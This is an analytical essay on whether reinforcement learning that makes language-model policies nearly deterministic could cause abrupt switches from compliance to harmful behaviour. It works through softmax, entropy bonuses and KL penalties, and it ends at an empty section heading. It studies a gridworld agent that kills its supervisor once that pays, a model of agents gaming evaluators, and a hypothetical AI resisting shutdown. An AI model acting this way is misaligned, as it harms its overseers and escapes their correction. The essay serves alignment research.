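# Whether nearly deterministic policies from reinforcement learning bring back abrupt flips in behaviour

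## The question and the concepts it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring the results with a number called the reward, and making the actions that scored well more likely. Developers use it on language models to improve their reasoning and make them follow instructions. After this training, models often choose with much less randomness. This matters for the AI safety question of whether the behaviour of such a system also changes slowly as it slowly becomes more capable, or can switch from one course of action to another almost at once.

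### An agent that complies until the shortcut pays

*A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*, by Michaël Trazzi, shows the kind of switch at issue in a small computer game based on Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (2016). The agent, Link, moves around a grid and collects hearts worth 1 point each. Link is supposed to get hearts by putting crystals in a hole for a shopkeeper, who plays the supervisor, but can also kill the shopkeeper and run the heart machine directly, which is forbidden. Link loses 100 points for trying the machine while the shopkeeper is alive, and loses 10 for a shot that fails to kill the shopkeeper. Each episode lasts 200 steps. Link's bow kills half the time during the first 100 steps and every time during the last 100. After 2,000 episodes of training, Link worked for the shopkeeper during the first half, then killed the shopkeeper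 and took over the machine during the second.

Only the chance of a successful shot changed, while the scoring rules stayed the same. A rough calculation shows how this can change the agent's choice. Suppose that having the shopkeeper out of the way is worth 5 more than carrying on with the work (an invented figure), and that Link goes back to work after a miss. If the shot succeeds with probability p, shooting is worth 5p − 10(1 − p) more than complying. This comes to −0.10 at p = 0.66 and +0.05 at p = 0.67. The two options are equal at p = 2/3, so an agent that always takes the better option switches from never shooting to always shooting as p rises past that point.

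In Trazzi's game, p goes from 0.5 to 1 in one step, skipping the interesting region in between. A commenter asked for an agent whose capability grows organically, and Trazzi replied that ordinary reinforcement learning would probably still produce correct behaviour up to some threshold and an attack beyond it, however many levels of capability lay in between. The game does not test this prediction. Link learned to attack by trial and error over many episodes, and Trazzi concedes that it neither modelled the supervisor nor concealed anything. So the game is a good illustration of a crossing point, but only a loose one of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is strong.

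### Policies, randomness and training

A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. For example, it might give "comply" a probability of 90% and "shortcut" a probability of 10%. When the policy is a trained language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The value of an action is the average total reward that follows it.

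An argmax policy always takes the action with the highest value. If complying has a value of 1.00 and a shortcut has a value of 0.99, the policy always complies, but raising the shortcut's value to 1.01 makes the policy always take the shortcut.

In a softmax policy, an action's probability rises smoothly with its value, in proportion to exp(value / smoothing strength). With a smoothing strength of 0.1, the same rise from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the probability of the shortcut from 47.5% to 52.5%, which hardly anyone would notice. With a smoothing strength of 0.001, it moves from less than 0.01% to more than 99.99%, so the softmax policy is practically an argmax policy. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves the general result that optimal policies can jump when actions are close to tied, and that a training bonus for randomness removes the jumps.

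Policy entropy measures how spread out a policy's action probabilities are. It is the average of −log(probability) over the actions the policy takes. Two actions at 50/50 give 0.69 (with natural logarithms), 90/10 gives 0.33, 99/1 gives 0.06, and a fully deterministic policy gives zero. For language models, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it token by token and then averages over whole responses and many prompts. A model could have almost no entropy at nearly every token and still have its probability split at the one token where it commits to complying or not, and that token would barely change the average.

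The usual training method is the policy gradient, which *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard way to strengthen reasoning in language models. Training makes each action the policy tries more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how much better it did than the policy's average in that situation. If a policy is equally likely to comply or take a shortcut, and complying earns 1 while the shortcut earns 0, the average is 0.5. Complying then has an advantage of +0.5 and the shortcut −0.5, so the update makes complying more likely. The next batch contains more compliance, and the shift continues. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, describes this as a feedback loop that ends in entropy collapse, the fall of policy entropy towards zero. Once the policy stops trying an action, it gets no reward from that action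 to learn from, even if the action has since become the better one.

Many training set-ups also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.) Suppose the reference model complies 90% of the time and takes a shortcut 10% of the time, and training moves the policy to 50/50. The divergence is then 0.51, and with a coefficient of 0.1 the penalty is 0.051. The move from 10% to 50% shortcuts makes up for that penalty only if the shortcut's reward exceeds the reward for complying by about 0.13 or more. A slightly higher reward therefore doesn't justify a large move.

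Sampling temperature is set when a finished model is used, whereas the smoothing strength, which is easily confused with it, is part of the training objective. A model gives every token a raw score, or logit, and the user's software divides the logits by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If "comply" leads "shortcut" by 2 in logits, the model complies 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability that it complies approaches 100%. A user can therefore make a fairly random model deterministic, or add some randomness to a nearly deterministic one, without retraining.

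### The sharp left turn

Abrupt switches matter because they resemble a well-known prediction about advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, called it the "sharp left turn". He guesses that some team will eventually have an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He predicts that at the same moment its alignment, the fit between what it pursues and what its developers intended, will turn out to be shallow.

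The reason Soares gives is an asymmetry between competence and goals. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so learning systems are drawn towards competence. A competent system's goals can vary freely, and nothing pulls them towards the developers' wishes with comparable force. Competence also brings incentives that work against the developers' patches. On this account, a system trained to accept shutdown will come to see that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors appetites that happened to spread their genes, but when humans became able to reason about spreading genes, they did not adopt it as a goal and instead invented condoms.

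Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reviewed the debate that followed in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* in January 2025. He puts the most weight on the arrival of new options. Humans have much the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, but by generating ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them, they created choices, from ice cream to video games, that did not exist when their drives evolved. An AI that can do the same will keep changing its own situation, so its good behaviour with the old options is weak evidence of how it will behave with new ones.

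Byrnes presents an opposing argument from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, who say that alignment should generalise further than capabilities because it is easier to know what one wants than how to get it. For example, someone can firmly oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. An AI that has absorbed human preferences could likewise apply them to things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes thinks the disagreement is about whether such a motive would survive repeated major changes in the system's ideas and options. He leans towards thinking it would not, but doesn't claim much certainty.

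Neither Soares's nor Byrnes's argument requires behaviour to flip at a single point. Soares says that recursive self-improvement, where an AI rewrites itself into ever more capable versions, is one way the sharp left turn could happen but not a requirement. Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, and tells a commenter that it need not happen overnight. A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the important gap is between failures that people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observers, and that crossing this gap gradually does not remove it. Alignment could also fail because goals drift slowly or because capability itself jumps. Most of the case for a sharp left turn would therefore survive evidence that trained models change smoothly, and evidence that they flip would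 not be enough to establish it.

### Where an abrupt change could come from

A policy that always chooses the highest-valued action can flip abruptly even when capability rises smoothly and the value of each action changes smoothly with it. The best action is either one or the other, so the policy switches at the point where their values cross.

This threshold differs from the one in *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* (2026), a forum post about what systems are able to do. In one of its examples, chess engines gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. A grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. The engines' success rate rose steeply over that decade, without any abrupt flip in their choices. A gradual rise in skill can still cause such a flip. In the calculation for Link, attacking becomes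 the better option at a success rate of two thirds, so an argmax agent would change its behaviour completely at that point, while its skill was still improving.

Written out, the argument that nearly deterministic policies bring back abrupt flips has four premises:

1. Growing capability carries some harmful option past a crossing point, so that it becomes the best option by the measure the policy maximises.
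2. The options are discrete.
3. The policy follows the values: when the best action changes, the system's behaviour changes with it.
4. Little randomness remains in the policy.

If all four hold, a small gain in capability takes the system from almost never choosing the harmful option to almost always choosing it, which is a behavioural flip.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives premise 1 some theoretical support. It proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal brings about catastrophe unless the stand-in carries an astronomical amount of information. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a well-chosen stand-in still gives better results than the status quo. The same objective can thus be useful at one level of capability and catastrophic at a higher one, but the proof gives little indication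 of how wide a range of capability the transition spans.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) comes closer to describing a crossing point. In its model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among aspects of its work, only some of which the evaluator can see. Wang and Huang conjecture that below a critical budget the agent puts all its effort into the work, and that above it the agent also puts some into making its output harder to evaluate. The agent's objective stays fixed as its budget grows. They have not proved this conjecture, and have not ruled out that the advantage of gaming the evaluator could appear and disappear as the budget increases.

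The same model shows why premise 2 is needed. Effort is divisible, so if the returns to gaming the evaluator diminish, an agent that maximises exactly can put a small share of its budget into gaming just past the threshold and add more as the budget grows, with no jump. Killing the shopkeeper is not divisible in this way. Many real harms could be of either kind. Padding an answer to please a grader is a matter of degree, whereas copying one's own weights to an outside server is much closer to yes or no. If gaming took a fixed amount of effort before it yielded anything, there would be a jump even though effort is divisible.

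Premise 3 may be the weakest of the four, though it sounds almost trivial. In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) returned to Trazzi's game. Trazzi's agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every situation and action. It made the switch, but failed badly if its starting position changed. Ashcraft and colleagues trained neural networks with PPO, a common policy gradient method, on a version with randomised positions and a greater reward advantage for attacking once Link had the stronger bow. The switch never emerged. The agent learned the shopkeeper's task, then stopped exploring and kept to it. The networks were capable of the switch, however. When the researchers deliberately trained it in by rewarding only the attack whenever Link held the stronger bow, PPO agents that received the bow mid-episode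 behaved as intended in 75% to 88% of episodes. Ordinary training had given the agent no way to discover that attacking would earn more reward. This is one toy environment, but it shows a tension between premises 3 and 4, since the loss of randomness that would make a flip sharp can also keep the policy from finding the new best action.

### Three axes of change

"A small gain in capability" can mean different things, and an experiment on one of them may tell us little about the others.

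On the input axis, a single finished model receives slightly different inputs. Link's switch was of this kind, because the policy was fixed and could observe the stronger bow. For a language model, the difference might be a new tool, or notes from earlier work that make a plan feasible. The model doesn't need to explore at that point, because its weights already determine how it responds to the new input. Testers can vary the input in small steps and look for the flip.

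On the training axis, the weights change, and the comparison is between an earlier training step and a later one. A policy that has stopped trying the alternatives may never respond to the crossing point, or may respond long after passing it. The PPO agents of Ashcraft and colleagues got stuck in this way.

On the generation axis, we compare separately released models, such as this year's and last year's. A new model may start reinforcement learning from a fresh base model that still has plenty of randomness, and so find an option that its predecessor had stopped trying. Two neighbouring generations can then behave very differently even though neither changed abruptly during its own training, and there is no model in between to test.

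Soares's prediction most naturally fits the generation axis or a single very large training run. Byrnes's version is harder to place because the axis depends on how the AI learns. An AI that accumulates knowledge in its notes while its weights stay fixed moves along the input axis, while one that keeps updating its weights as it works moves along the training axis, possibly long after its developers have finished testing it.

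## Why exact maximisation makes choices jump and randomness smooths them

Whether behaviour flips when one option overtakes another in value depends on how a policy turns values into choices. Suppose an agent can comply, which is worth 1, or defect, which is worth 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If defection succeeds with probability p, it is worth 2p on average. Complying is better until p reaches the crossing point of 0.5, above which defecting is better.

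### Smooth values, abrupt choices

Xu's theorems cover longer tasks, in which an agent acts many times and each action affects what it can do later. The agent adds up its rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full size. The optimal value of an action is the expected total if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

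These values change continuously with the reward. If no reward changes by more than ε, the agent's discounted total can change by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The optimal values are therefore Lipschitz continuous in the reward, with constant 1/(1 − γ). A long horizon can make them very sensitive to the reward without making them jump. With γ = 0.99, for example, the constant is 100, so a change of 0.001 in the rewards moves a value by at most 0.1.

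The set of best actions, however, changes abruptly. In the example, it contains only "comply" below p = 0.5, both actions at exactly 0.5, and only "defect" above it. Xu uses Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result about how the solutions of a maximisation problem respond to changes in the problem, to show that this set is upper hemicontinuous. This means, roughly, that if an action stays best while the rewards approach some limit, it is still among the best at the limit. Complying is best as p rises towards 0.5, so it is still one of the best actions at 0.5. The same is true of defecting as p falls towards 0.5. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an action that is among the best at the limit is also among the best nearby, and in the example any move away from 0.5 removes one of the two actions from the set.

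Upper hemicontinuity does guarantee that a tiny change in reward cannot make an action the best if its value was well below the best, so a near tie always comes before a switch. Anyone who could read the values would see the gap closing well in advance, but the actions of an argmax policy would show no change until the switch.

Xu proves that the policy is stable if every situation has a unique best action, under the given reward function and all sufficiently similar ones. A language model picks tokens from a finite vocabulary and cannot move slightly from one token to another, so stability means that a small enough change in the rewards leaves its choice the same. If the best action's value exceeds the runner-up's by g, changing the rewards by less than g(1 − γ)/2 cannot reverse their order, because each value moves by less than g/2. For g = 1 and γ = 0.99, the order is safe if the rewards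 change by less than 0.005.

When two actions tie for best, even a tiny change in the rewards can switch the policy's choice. To prove this, Xu starts from rewards under which two actions have exactly the same optimal value and the policy picks one of them. Xu then raises the other action's value by ε and works backwards to the rewards that would produce the new values. These differ from the original rewards by at most ε(1 + γ), which is less than 2ε. The other action is now the only best one, so the policy has to take it, however small ε is.

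Splitting ties evenly doesn't prevent the jump. If a policy gives each of m tied actions a probability of 1/m, the slightest nudge in favour of one action moves all the probability to it. The total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute changes in their action probabilities, so it is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. For this jump, the distance is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

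Xu says exact ties are common in language, where many phrasings continue a text equally well. For the argument about capability, I think it doesn't matter how rare they are. If complying is clearly best today, defecting will clearly be best later, and their values change continuously in between, then the two must be tied at some point.

Many of the jumps that ties allow would be harmless, such as a switch between two synonyms. The worrying ones involve actions that earn the same reward but differ in ways people care about. Xu gives the example of a model rewarded only for correct answers, which earns as much for ignoring the requested format as for following it. Adding a tiny bonus for the right format makes the optimal behaviour switch to that format abruptly rather than gradually. Developers can use this deliberately, for instance by adding a small length penalty to select the shortest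 of several equally accurate answers. But a tiny unintended difference in reward could select a harmful option in the same way. This reasoning applies to optimal policies, which a real training run may not reach.

### From reward to capability

Xu varies only the reward, so the chance that an action has a given effect stays fixed. In the sharp-left-turn argument, the reward can stay the same while the agent becomes more capable. Applying the theorems to that case goes beyond what the paper proves.

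The inference holds for the one-step example. An agent whose defection succeeds 60% of the time faces average payoffs of 1 for not defecting and 1.2 for defecting, and so does an agent whose defection always succeeds but pays only 1.2. A gain in capability is therefore mathematically equivalent to a rise in reward in this example.

In longer tasks, capability changes how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. The proof that values are smooth extends to this case. If a gain in capability shifts at most a fraction δ of the probability from some outcomes to others, no optimal value changes by more than γδ/(1 − γ) times the difference in value between the best and worst situations. Small gains in capability therefore still produce small changes in value, and the best of a discrete set of actions still switches where two values cross.

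Optimal value, though, assumes that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that always chose the right next token could already write a working cyberattack, since every character it needs is in the vocabulary, so the optimal value of starting the attack would not depend on the model's skill. For capability to matter, the value of a plan has to reflect how well this particular agent would carry out the later steps, as p does in the example. I would read the claim that a more capable model acquires "new options" the same way. The tokens were always available, but before, the model could not string them together well enough for the plan to be worthwhile.

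On this reading, smoothing also has a limit. Randomness can keep small changes in p from causing large changes in behaviour, but p itself might change a lot at once. Byrnes's version of the sharp left turn relies on systems that keep producing new ideas, and a single good idea might raise p from 0.1 to 0.9. A softmax policy with a smoothing strength of 0.5 would then go from defecting 17% of the time to 83%.

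### How an entropy bonus turns the jump into a slope

Let q be the probability that the agent defects. Its average reward is (1 − q) + 2pq, which equals 1 + (2p − 1)q. Plotted against q, this is a straight line, and the highest point of a sloping line is at one of its ends. When p rises past 0.5, the slope changes from negative to positive, so the highest point jumps directly from q = 0 to q = 1.

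An entropy bonus bends the line. The objective becomes 1 + (2p − 1)q + αH(q), where H(q) is the policy entropy and α is the smoothing strength. Entropy is greatest at q = 0.5 and drops very steeply near 0 and 1, so the objective now has a single peak somewhere between the ends. The slope at the peak is zero, which gives (2p − 1) + α log((1 − q)/q) = 0. Solving for q gives:

P(defect) = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2p) / α))

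This is the softmax policy for two actions. It also maximises an objective exactly, but that objective is curved. The table gives the probability of defecting for three smoothing strengths.

| Chance of success p | α = 0.5 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 1.8% | practically 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98.2% | practically 100% |

The transition width is the range of p over which the probability of defecting goes from 10% to 90%. The log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of defecting divided by the probability of complying) are about −2.2 at 10% and +2.2 at 90%. To get from one to the other, the value gap has to change by about 4.4α. The gap is 2p − 1, which changes twice as fast as p, so the transition width is about 2.2α.

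The transition runs from about p = 0.445 to p = 0.555 with α = 0.05, and from 0.4945 to 0.5055 with α = 0.005. With α = 0.5, the width would be 1.1, which is more than the whole range of p, so the transition never completes. That agent defects 12% of the time even when defection never works, and complies just as often when defection always works.

How abrupt this looks from outside depends on how fast p rises. If it rises by 0.2 a year, the move from 10% to 90% defection takes between six and seven months with α = 0.05, and about 20 days with α = 0.005. A smaller α also gives less warning. A tester who runs 1,000 trials should expect to see about one defection when its probability reaches 0.1%. With α = 0.05 this happens at p = 0.33, about ten months before the crossing point, and with α = 0.005 at p = 0.48, about one month before.

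Smoothing makes the agent sometimes take the worse option. At p = 0.4, defecting is worth 0.2 less than complying. With α = 0.5 the agent still defects 40% of the time and loses 0.08 on average, while with α = 0.05 it loses less than 0.004. Xu treats this loss of reward as the main drawback of the entropy bonus and adds that the extra randomness may let through subtly flawed or fabricated text. For safety, taking the worse option is partly useful, because early defections also warn the testers. But a developer who cares mainly about reward has a reason to reduce α, which would also reduce the warning.

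Xu proves a general version for tasks of any length. Let ‖R1 − R2‖ be the largest difference between two reward functions over all situations and actions. The total variation distance between the two optimal softmax policies, in any situation, is then at most:

‖R1 − R2‖ / (2α(1 − γ))

The factor 1/(1 − γ) measures how sensitive values are to rewards, as before, and 1/(2α) measures how sensitive softmax probabilities are to values. The theorem covers models trained on several reward models at once, whose rewards Xu represents as a weighted blend. A single reward is the simplest case. The theorem assumes that the weights depend on the situation but stay the same when the rewards change.

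Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if the rewards change by less than 2α(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.001 for α = 0.05 and 0.0001 for α = 0.005. As α goes to zero, so does the threshold, and the bound then allows a complete flip in response to even a tiny change in rewards.

A one-step choice between two tied actions shows that the policy can change as much as the upper bound allows. The example is needed because a bound that becomes useless doesn't prove that the policy becomes unstable, since the real change might be much smaller. If the reward of one action rises by a small δ and the other's falls by δ, the value gap grows by 2δ and the probability shifts by about δ/(2α), which is exactly what the bound permits.

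A nearly deterministic softmax policy has no jump, because any α above zero gives a continuous curve. But as α shrinks, the curve becomes so steep that testers who sample capability at ordinary intervals could not tell it from a jump.

### Starting from a reference model

Unlike an entropy bonus, which favours no action in particular, a KL penalty favours the actions the reference model already tends to take, so it changes the point at which one action becomes more likely than another.

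For a single decision, the objective is the average value minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. At the optimum, value(a) − β log(P(a)/P_ref(a)) must be the same for every action a, where P is the new policy's probability and P_ref the reference model's. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an action with a lower figure to one with a higher figure would improve the objective. Setting the figures for complying and defecting equal and rearranging gives:

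log-odds of defecting = reference log-odds + value gap / β

If the reference model defects half the time, its log-odds are zero and we get the earlier formula back, with β in place of α. If it defects one time in a million, its log-odds are about −13.8. The value gap then has to reach 13.8β before the trained policy defects half the time. In the example this happens at p = 0.5 + 6.9β:

- With β = 0.005, the policy reaches 50% defection at p = 0.535.
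- With β = 0.05, it reaches 50% at p = 0.845.
- With β = 0.1, it would need p = 1.19, which is impossible. Even if defection always succeeds, the policy defects only about 2% of the time.

The transition width does not depend on the reference probability and is still 2.2β. With β = 0.05, the policy goes from 10% to 90% defection between about p = 0.79 and p = 0.90. A low reference probability of defecting therefore delays the switch without making it more gradual. A tester sees a longer period in which the policy rarely defects, even though defecting is already better by a wide margin, and then a transition as steep as before. As β goes to zero, the delay and the width both vanish.

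The delay can be long for plans with several unusual steps. If a plan needs three steps and the reference model takes each with probability one in a thousand, the whole plan has a probability of one in a billion. Treated as a single choice, it needs a value gap of 20.7β.

Xu discusses the KL penalty more briefly than the entropy bonus, mainly as a tie-breaker that selects the optimal policy closest to the base model. It breaks ties because, in the formula above, the gap between two actions with the same value is zero, so the policy keeps the reference model's odds between them.

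A policy can maximise an objective exactly and still act at random. This caused some confusion in the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), an essay by Alex Turner and Garrett Baker about AI systems that search for highly rated plans. One commenter argued that conditional sampling from a generative model is basically the same as an argmax search with a penalty for departing from the model. Another objected that the two give very different results. Asked for a 600-token essay praising a company, GPT-3 would usually write something reasonable, whereas a search for the best-scoring 600 tokens would tend to return the word "good" over and over.

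The answer in the same discussion was that the KL penalty applies to the whole distribution of texts rather than to each text separately. The system maximises over distributions, and the best distribution can spread probability across many texts. Knowing that a system maximises something is therefore not enough to tell whether its behaviour jumps, because we also need to know what it maximises over and whether the objective is curved.

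### Graded actions and larger stakes

Even a deterministic policy can change gradually when its actions come in degrees, as with the divisible effort in Wang and Huang's model. Xu's stability theorem covers continuous actions: while the best action is unique, it changes only a little when the rewards change a little. Suppose an agent chooses how much effort x, from 0 to 1, to put into a shortcut, and the result is worth 1 + (2p − 1)x − x²/2. The best x is 0 up to p = 0.5 and 2p − 1 after that, so it rises without a jump to 0.2 at p = 0.6 and 0.4 at p = 0.7, even though the policy has no randomness. The term x²/2 represents diminishing returns and makes an otherwise linear objective curved, as entropy did.

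An exact maximiser's choice changes smoothly only if value has a single smooth peak. If a plan fails unless the agent carries it through, value peaks at no effort and again at full effort, and is lower in between. As capability grows, the second peak rises above the first, and the best choice jumps from no effort to full effort.

Tokens are discrete, but language models can still show graded behaviour because many small choices add up. For example, each extra flattering sentence in an answer has its own crossing point. If these points lie at different levels of capability, total flattery rises in small steps, even though each choice flips.

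Averaging over situations has a similar smoothing effect. Suppose a successful defection is worth k instead of 2, so the crossing point is p = 1/k. A set of test scenarios with k between 1.25 and 5 would have crossing points from p = 0.2 to p = 0.8. Averaged over the set, even a perfect argmax policy's defection rate would climb gently as p rose through that range. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that the policy is smooth in any one scenario, and testers would have to look at scenarios one at a time.

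Larger stakes make the switch steeper. The softmax formula depends only on the value gap divided by α, so multiplying every payoff by ten is equivalent to dividing α by ten. With α = 0.5 and the original payoffs, the probability of defecting rose from 40% at p = 0.4 to 60% at p = 0.6. If complying is worth 10 and defecting 20p, it rises from 1.8% to 98.2%. Training has not lowered α, so the policy is still as random as before in low-stakes decisions. If high-stakes decisions are rare, they barely affect the policy's average entropy, which can therefore stay high even when the policy switches steeply in the decisions that matter most.

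A longer horizon can also sharpen transitions by widening value gaps, even if neither α nor the reward for any single step changes. An advantage of 0.01 at every step forever adds up to a discounted total of 1 when γ = 0.99 and 10 when γ = 0.999.

However, these stakes are measured in reward, which need not match the stakes in the world. If training scores every task between 0 and 1 and counts only the final result, no value gap can be larger than 1, whether the task is a school exercise or running a power station. How much this limits the effect in practice would depend on how a model applies what it learned from such scores to decisions with much larger consequences, which the formula doesn't describe.

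### Do alignment arguments survive the change from argmax to softmax?

If so much depends on α, some arguments for AI risk might apply only to argmax agents. Commenters on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* debated this. The essay criticises agents that rate every possible plan and carry out the one with the highest rating. Turner and Baker conclude that searching all plans with argmax is a trap, because any rating procedure makes mistakes, and the more plans an agent considers, the more strongly it selects for plans that the procedure overrates (the optimizer's curse).

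Wei Dai, one of the commenters, worried that an AI that doesn't at least approximate argmax would be outcompeted by an otherwise equal AI that does, so it would be unfortunate if alignment required giving argmax up. Turner thought this was backwards, because an argmax agent wastes effort searching through plans that fool its own judgment and then defending itself against them, whereas a sensible agent would avoid thinking about most of those plans.

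Another commenter went further and predicted that no useful general AI would be built on argmax. The commenter argued that predictions about the distant future are very uncertain, so an agent that picks the highest of many such estimates is mostly selecting noise. Handling the uncertainty correctly, on this view, leads to something more like softmax. The commenter concluded that the standard alignment arguments rest on a misunderstanding to the extent that they assume argmax.

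Wei Dai asked which arguments were supposed to fail and offered a test case in which a superintelligent AI with a flawed utility function is ordered to shut down. The AI estimates that staying on is worth vastly more than shutting down, so a softmax policy, like an exact maximiser, would stay on with a probability close to 1. With a value gap of 1 and α = 0.05, the softmax formula gives a chance of about two in a billion that the agent accepts shutdown. Softmax differs noticeably from exact maximisation only when two options are close in value.

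The commenter replied that this example assumes the failure has already happened, and that softmax defeats the argument that any slight flaw in the utility function ends in doom because optimisation magnifies it. Since uncertainty compounds over time, the commenter expected plans for the far future to converge on "empowerment" whatever the utility function, so the effect of small flaws would fade. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay that develops this idea, describes empowerment as how much an agent's possible actions can influence the future. Knowledge, wealth and staying alive all increase it. Wei Dai still couldn't see why the original argument would fail if "softmax" replaced "argmax".

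By a rough calculation, randomness protects well against small errors but very little against large ones, so each side seems to be right about a different size of error. Suppose an agent considers a million plans that it rates equally, plus one bad plan that it overrates. An argmax policy picks the bad plan however small the error. A softmax policy with α = 0.05 picks it about seven times in a million if the error is 0.1, but half the time if the error is 0.69, which is the same 13.8 × 0.05 as in the KL example.

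Turner and Baker are concerned with large errors. They imagine a child who chooses plans by predicting how his mother would rate them, and who finds an absurd plan that scores 10 million where ordinary plans score 8 or 9. Even with α = 100,000, a softmax policy would choose the absurd plan almost every time, although it would choose a plan scoring 8 about as often as one scoring 9.

The appeal to empowerment doesn't help with Wei Dai's shutdown case either, and probably makes it worse. According to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an agent that is about to die has almost no empowerment. An agent that converges on seeking its own empowerment would therefore assign a larger difference in value between staying on and shutting down, which would make a softmax policy more nearly deterministic. The essay's optimistic conclusion depends on building an AI that seeks to empower people instead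 of itself, and the essay concedes that nobody could tell the two kinds apart from what they say and do alone.

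## How reinforcement learning makes language models nearly deterministic

The calculations so far treated the smoothing strength as a free parameter. Many recent recipes for training reasoning models effectively set it to zero, because their objectives include neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. These objectives don't reward randomness, so the trained policy keeps only whatever randomness training has not yet removed from the base model.

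### Most of the entropy goes early

The broadest measurements come from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They took 11 base models, which had learned only to predict text, and trained them on maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main algorithm was GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem (eight in these runs) and calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. They used no KL penalty.

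In every run, policy entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero. Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the fall came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps and 94% in the first 800. Accuracy rose on almost the same schedule, with 76% of the gain in the first 200 steps and 93% in the first 800.

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula connects the two:

R = −a exp(H) + b

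Here R is accuracy on test problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy rises from 37% at an entropy of 0.5 to 49% at 0.05. It cannot exceed 50%, because entropy cannot be negative. When fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the formula predicted their accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Using a different reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the curve.

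Other results in the same paper suggest that a model need not lose randomness to gain accuracy. When Cui and colleagues changed the training to keep entropy higher, accuracy improved, though they saw no clear relationship between the level of entropy they imposed and accuracy. They also point out that groups using other models, or training on text that the policy itself had not generated, saw different patterns. The formula seems to describe what happens when nobody intervenes to keep entropy up.

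### Why likely actions become more likely

For a small policy gradient update, Cui and colleagues show that the entropy in a given situation changes by roughly:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of action a, A(a) is its advantage, and Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls if more likely actions tend to have higher advantages, and rises if less likely actions do. The derivation assumes that each situation has separate logits, which is not true of a real neural network.

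Suppose a policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, so its entropy is 0.325, and the learning rate is 1. If A gets a reward of 1 and B gets 0, the average reward is 0.9, so A's advantage is +0.1 and B's is −0.9. Multiplying each advantage by the action's probability gives logit changes of +0.09 for A and −0.09 for B. The policy moves to 91.5% A, and entropy falls to 0.291.

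Swapping the rewards changes the logits by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the policy moves to 88.3% A and entropy rises to 0.362. The formula predicts a change of 0.036 in both cases, close to the actual changes of 0.034 and 0.037. If B keeps earning the higher reward, entropy keeps rising until the policy reaches 50/50, then falls as the policy increasingly favours B.

Entropy falls in practice because the answers a base model is most likely to give are already better than average. In the runs that Cui and colleagues tracked, the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model loses randomness fastest on problems it already mostly got right. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the rule on models trained with six objectives. Excluding runs that had broken down, the rule correctly predicted whether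 entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases.

The fall in entropy is also self-reinforcing. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *STARE* that entropy can rise again when training rewards rare tokens or penalises likely ones, but a policy with less entropy samples fewer rare tokens to reward. However, they find that the upward and downward pushes on entropy nearly cancel out over a large batch. Giving rare, rewarded tokens slightly more weight is enough to turn the fall into a rise.

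A model's answers can keep losing diversity after it solves every training problem. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, where they trained a very small transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. Every correct path earned a reward of 1, with no average subtracted, so training kept reinforcing whichever correct paths the model sampled. This continued loss may not occur with GRPO, because a group of answers that are all correct has zero advantage and causes no update.

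### Clipping and rounding

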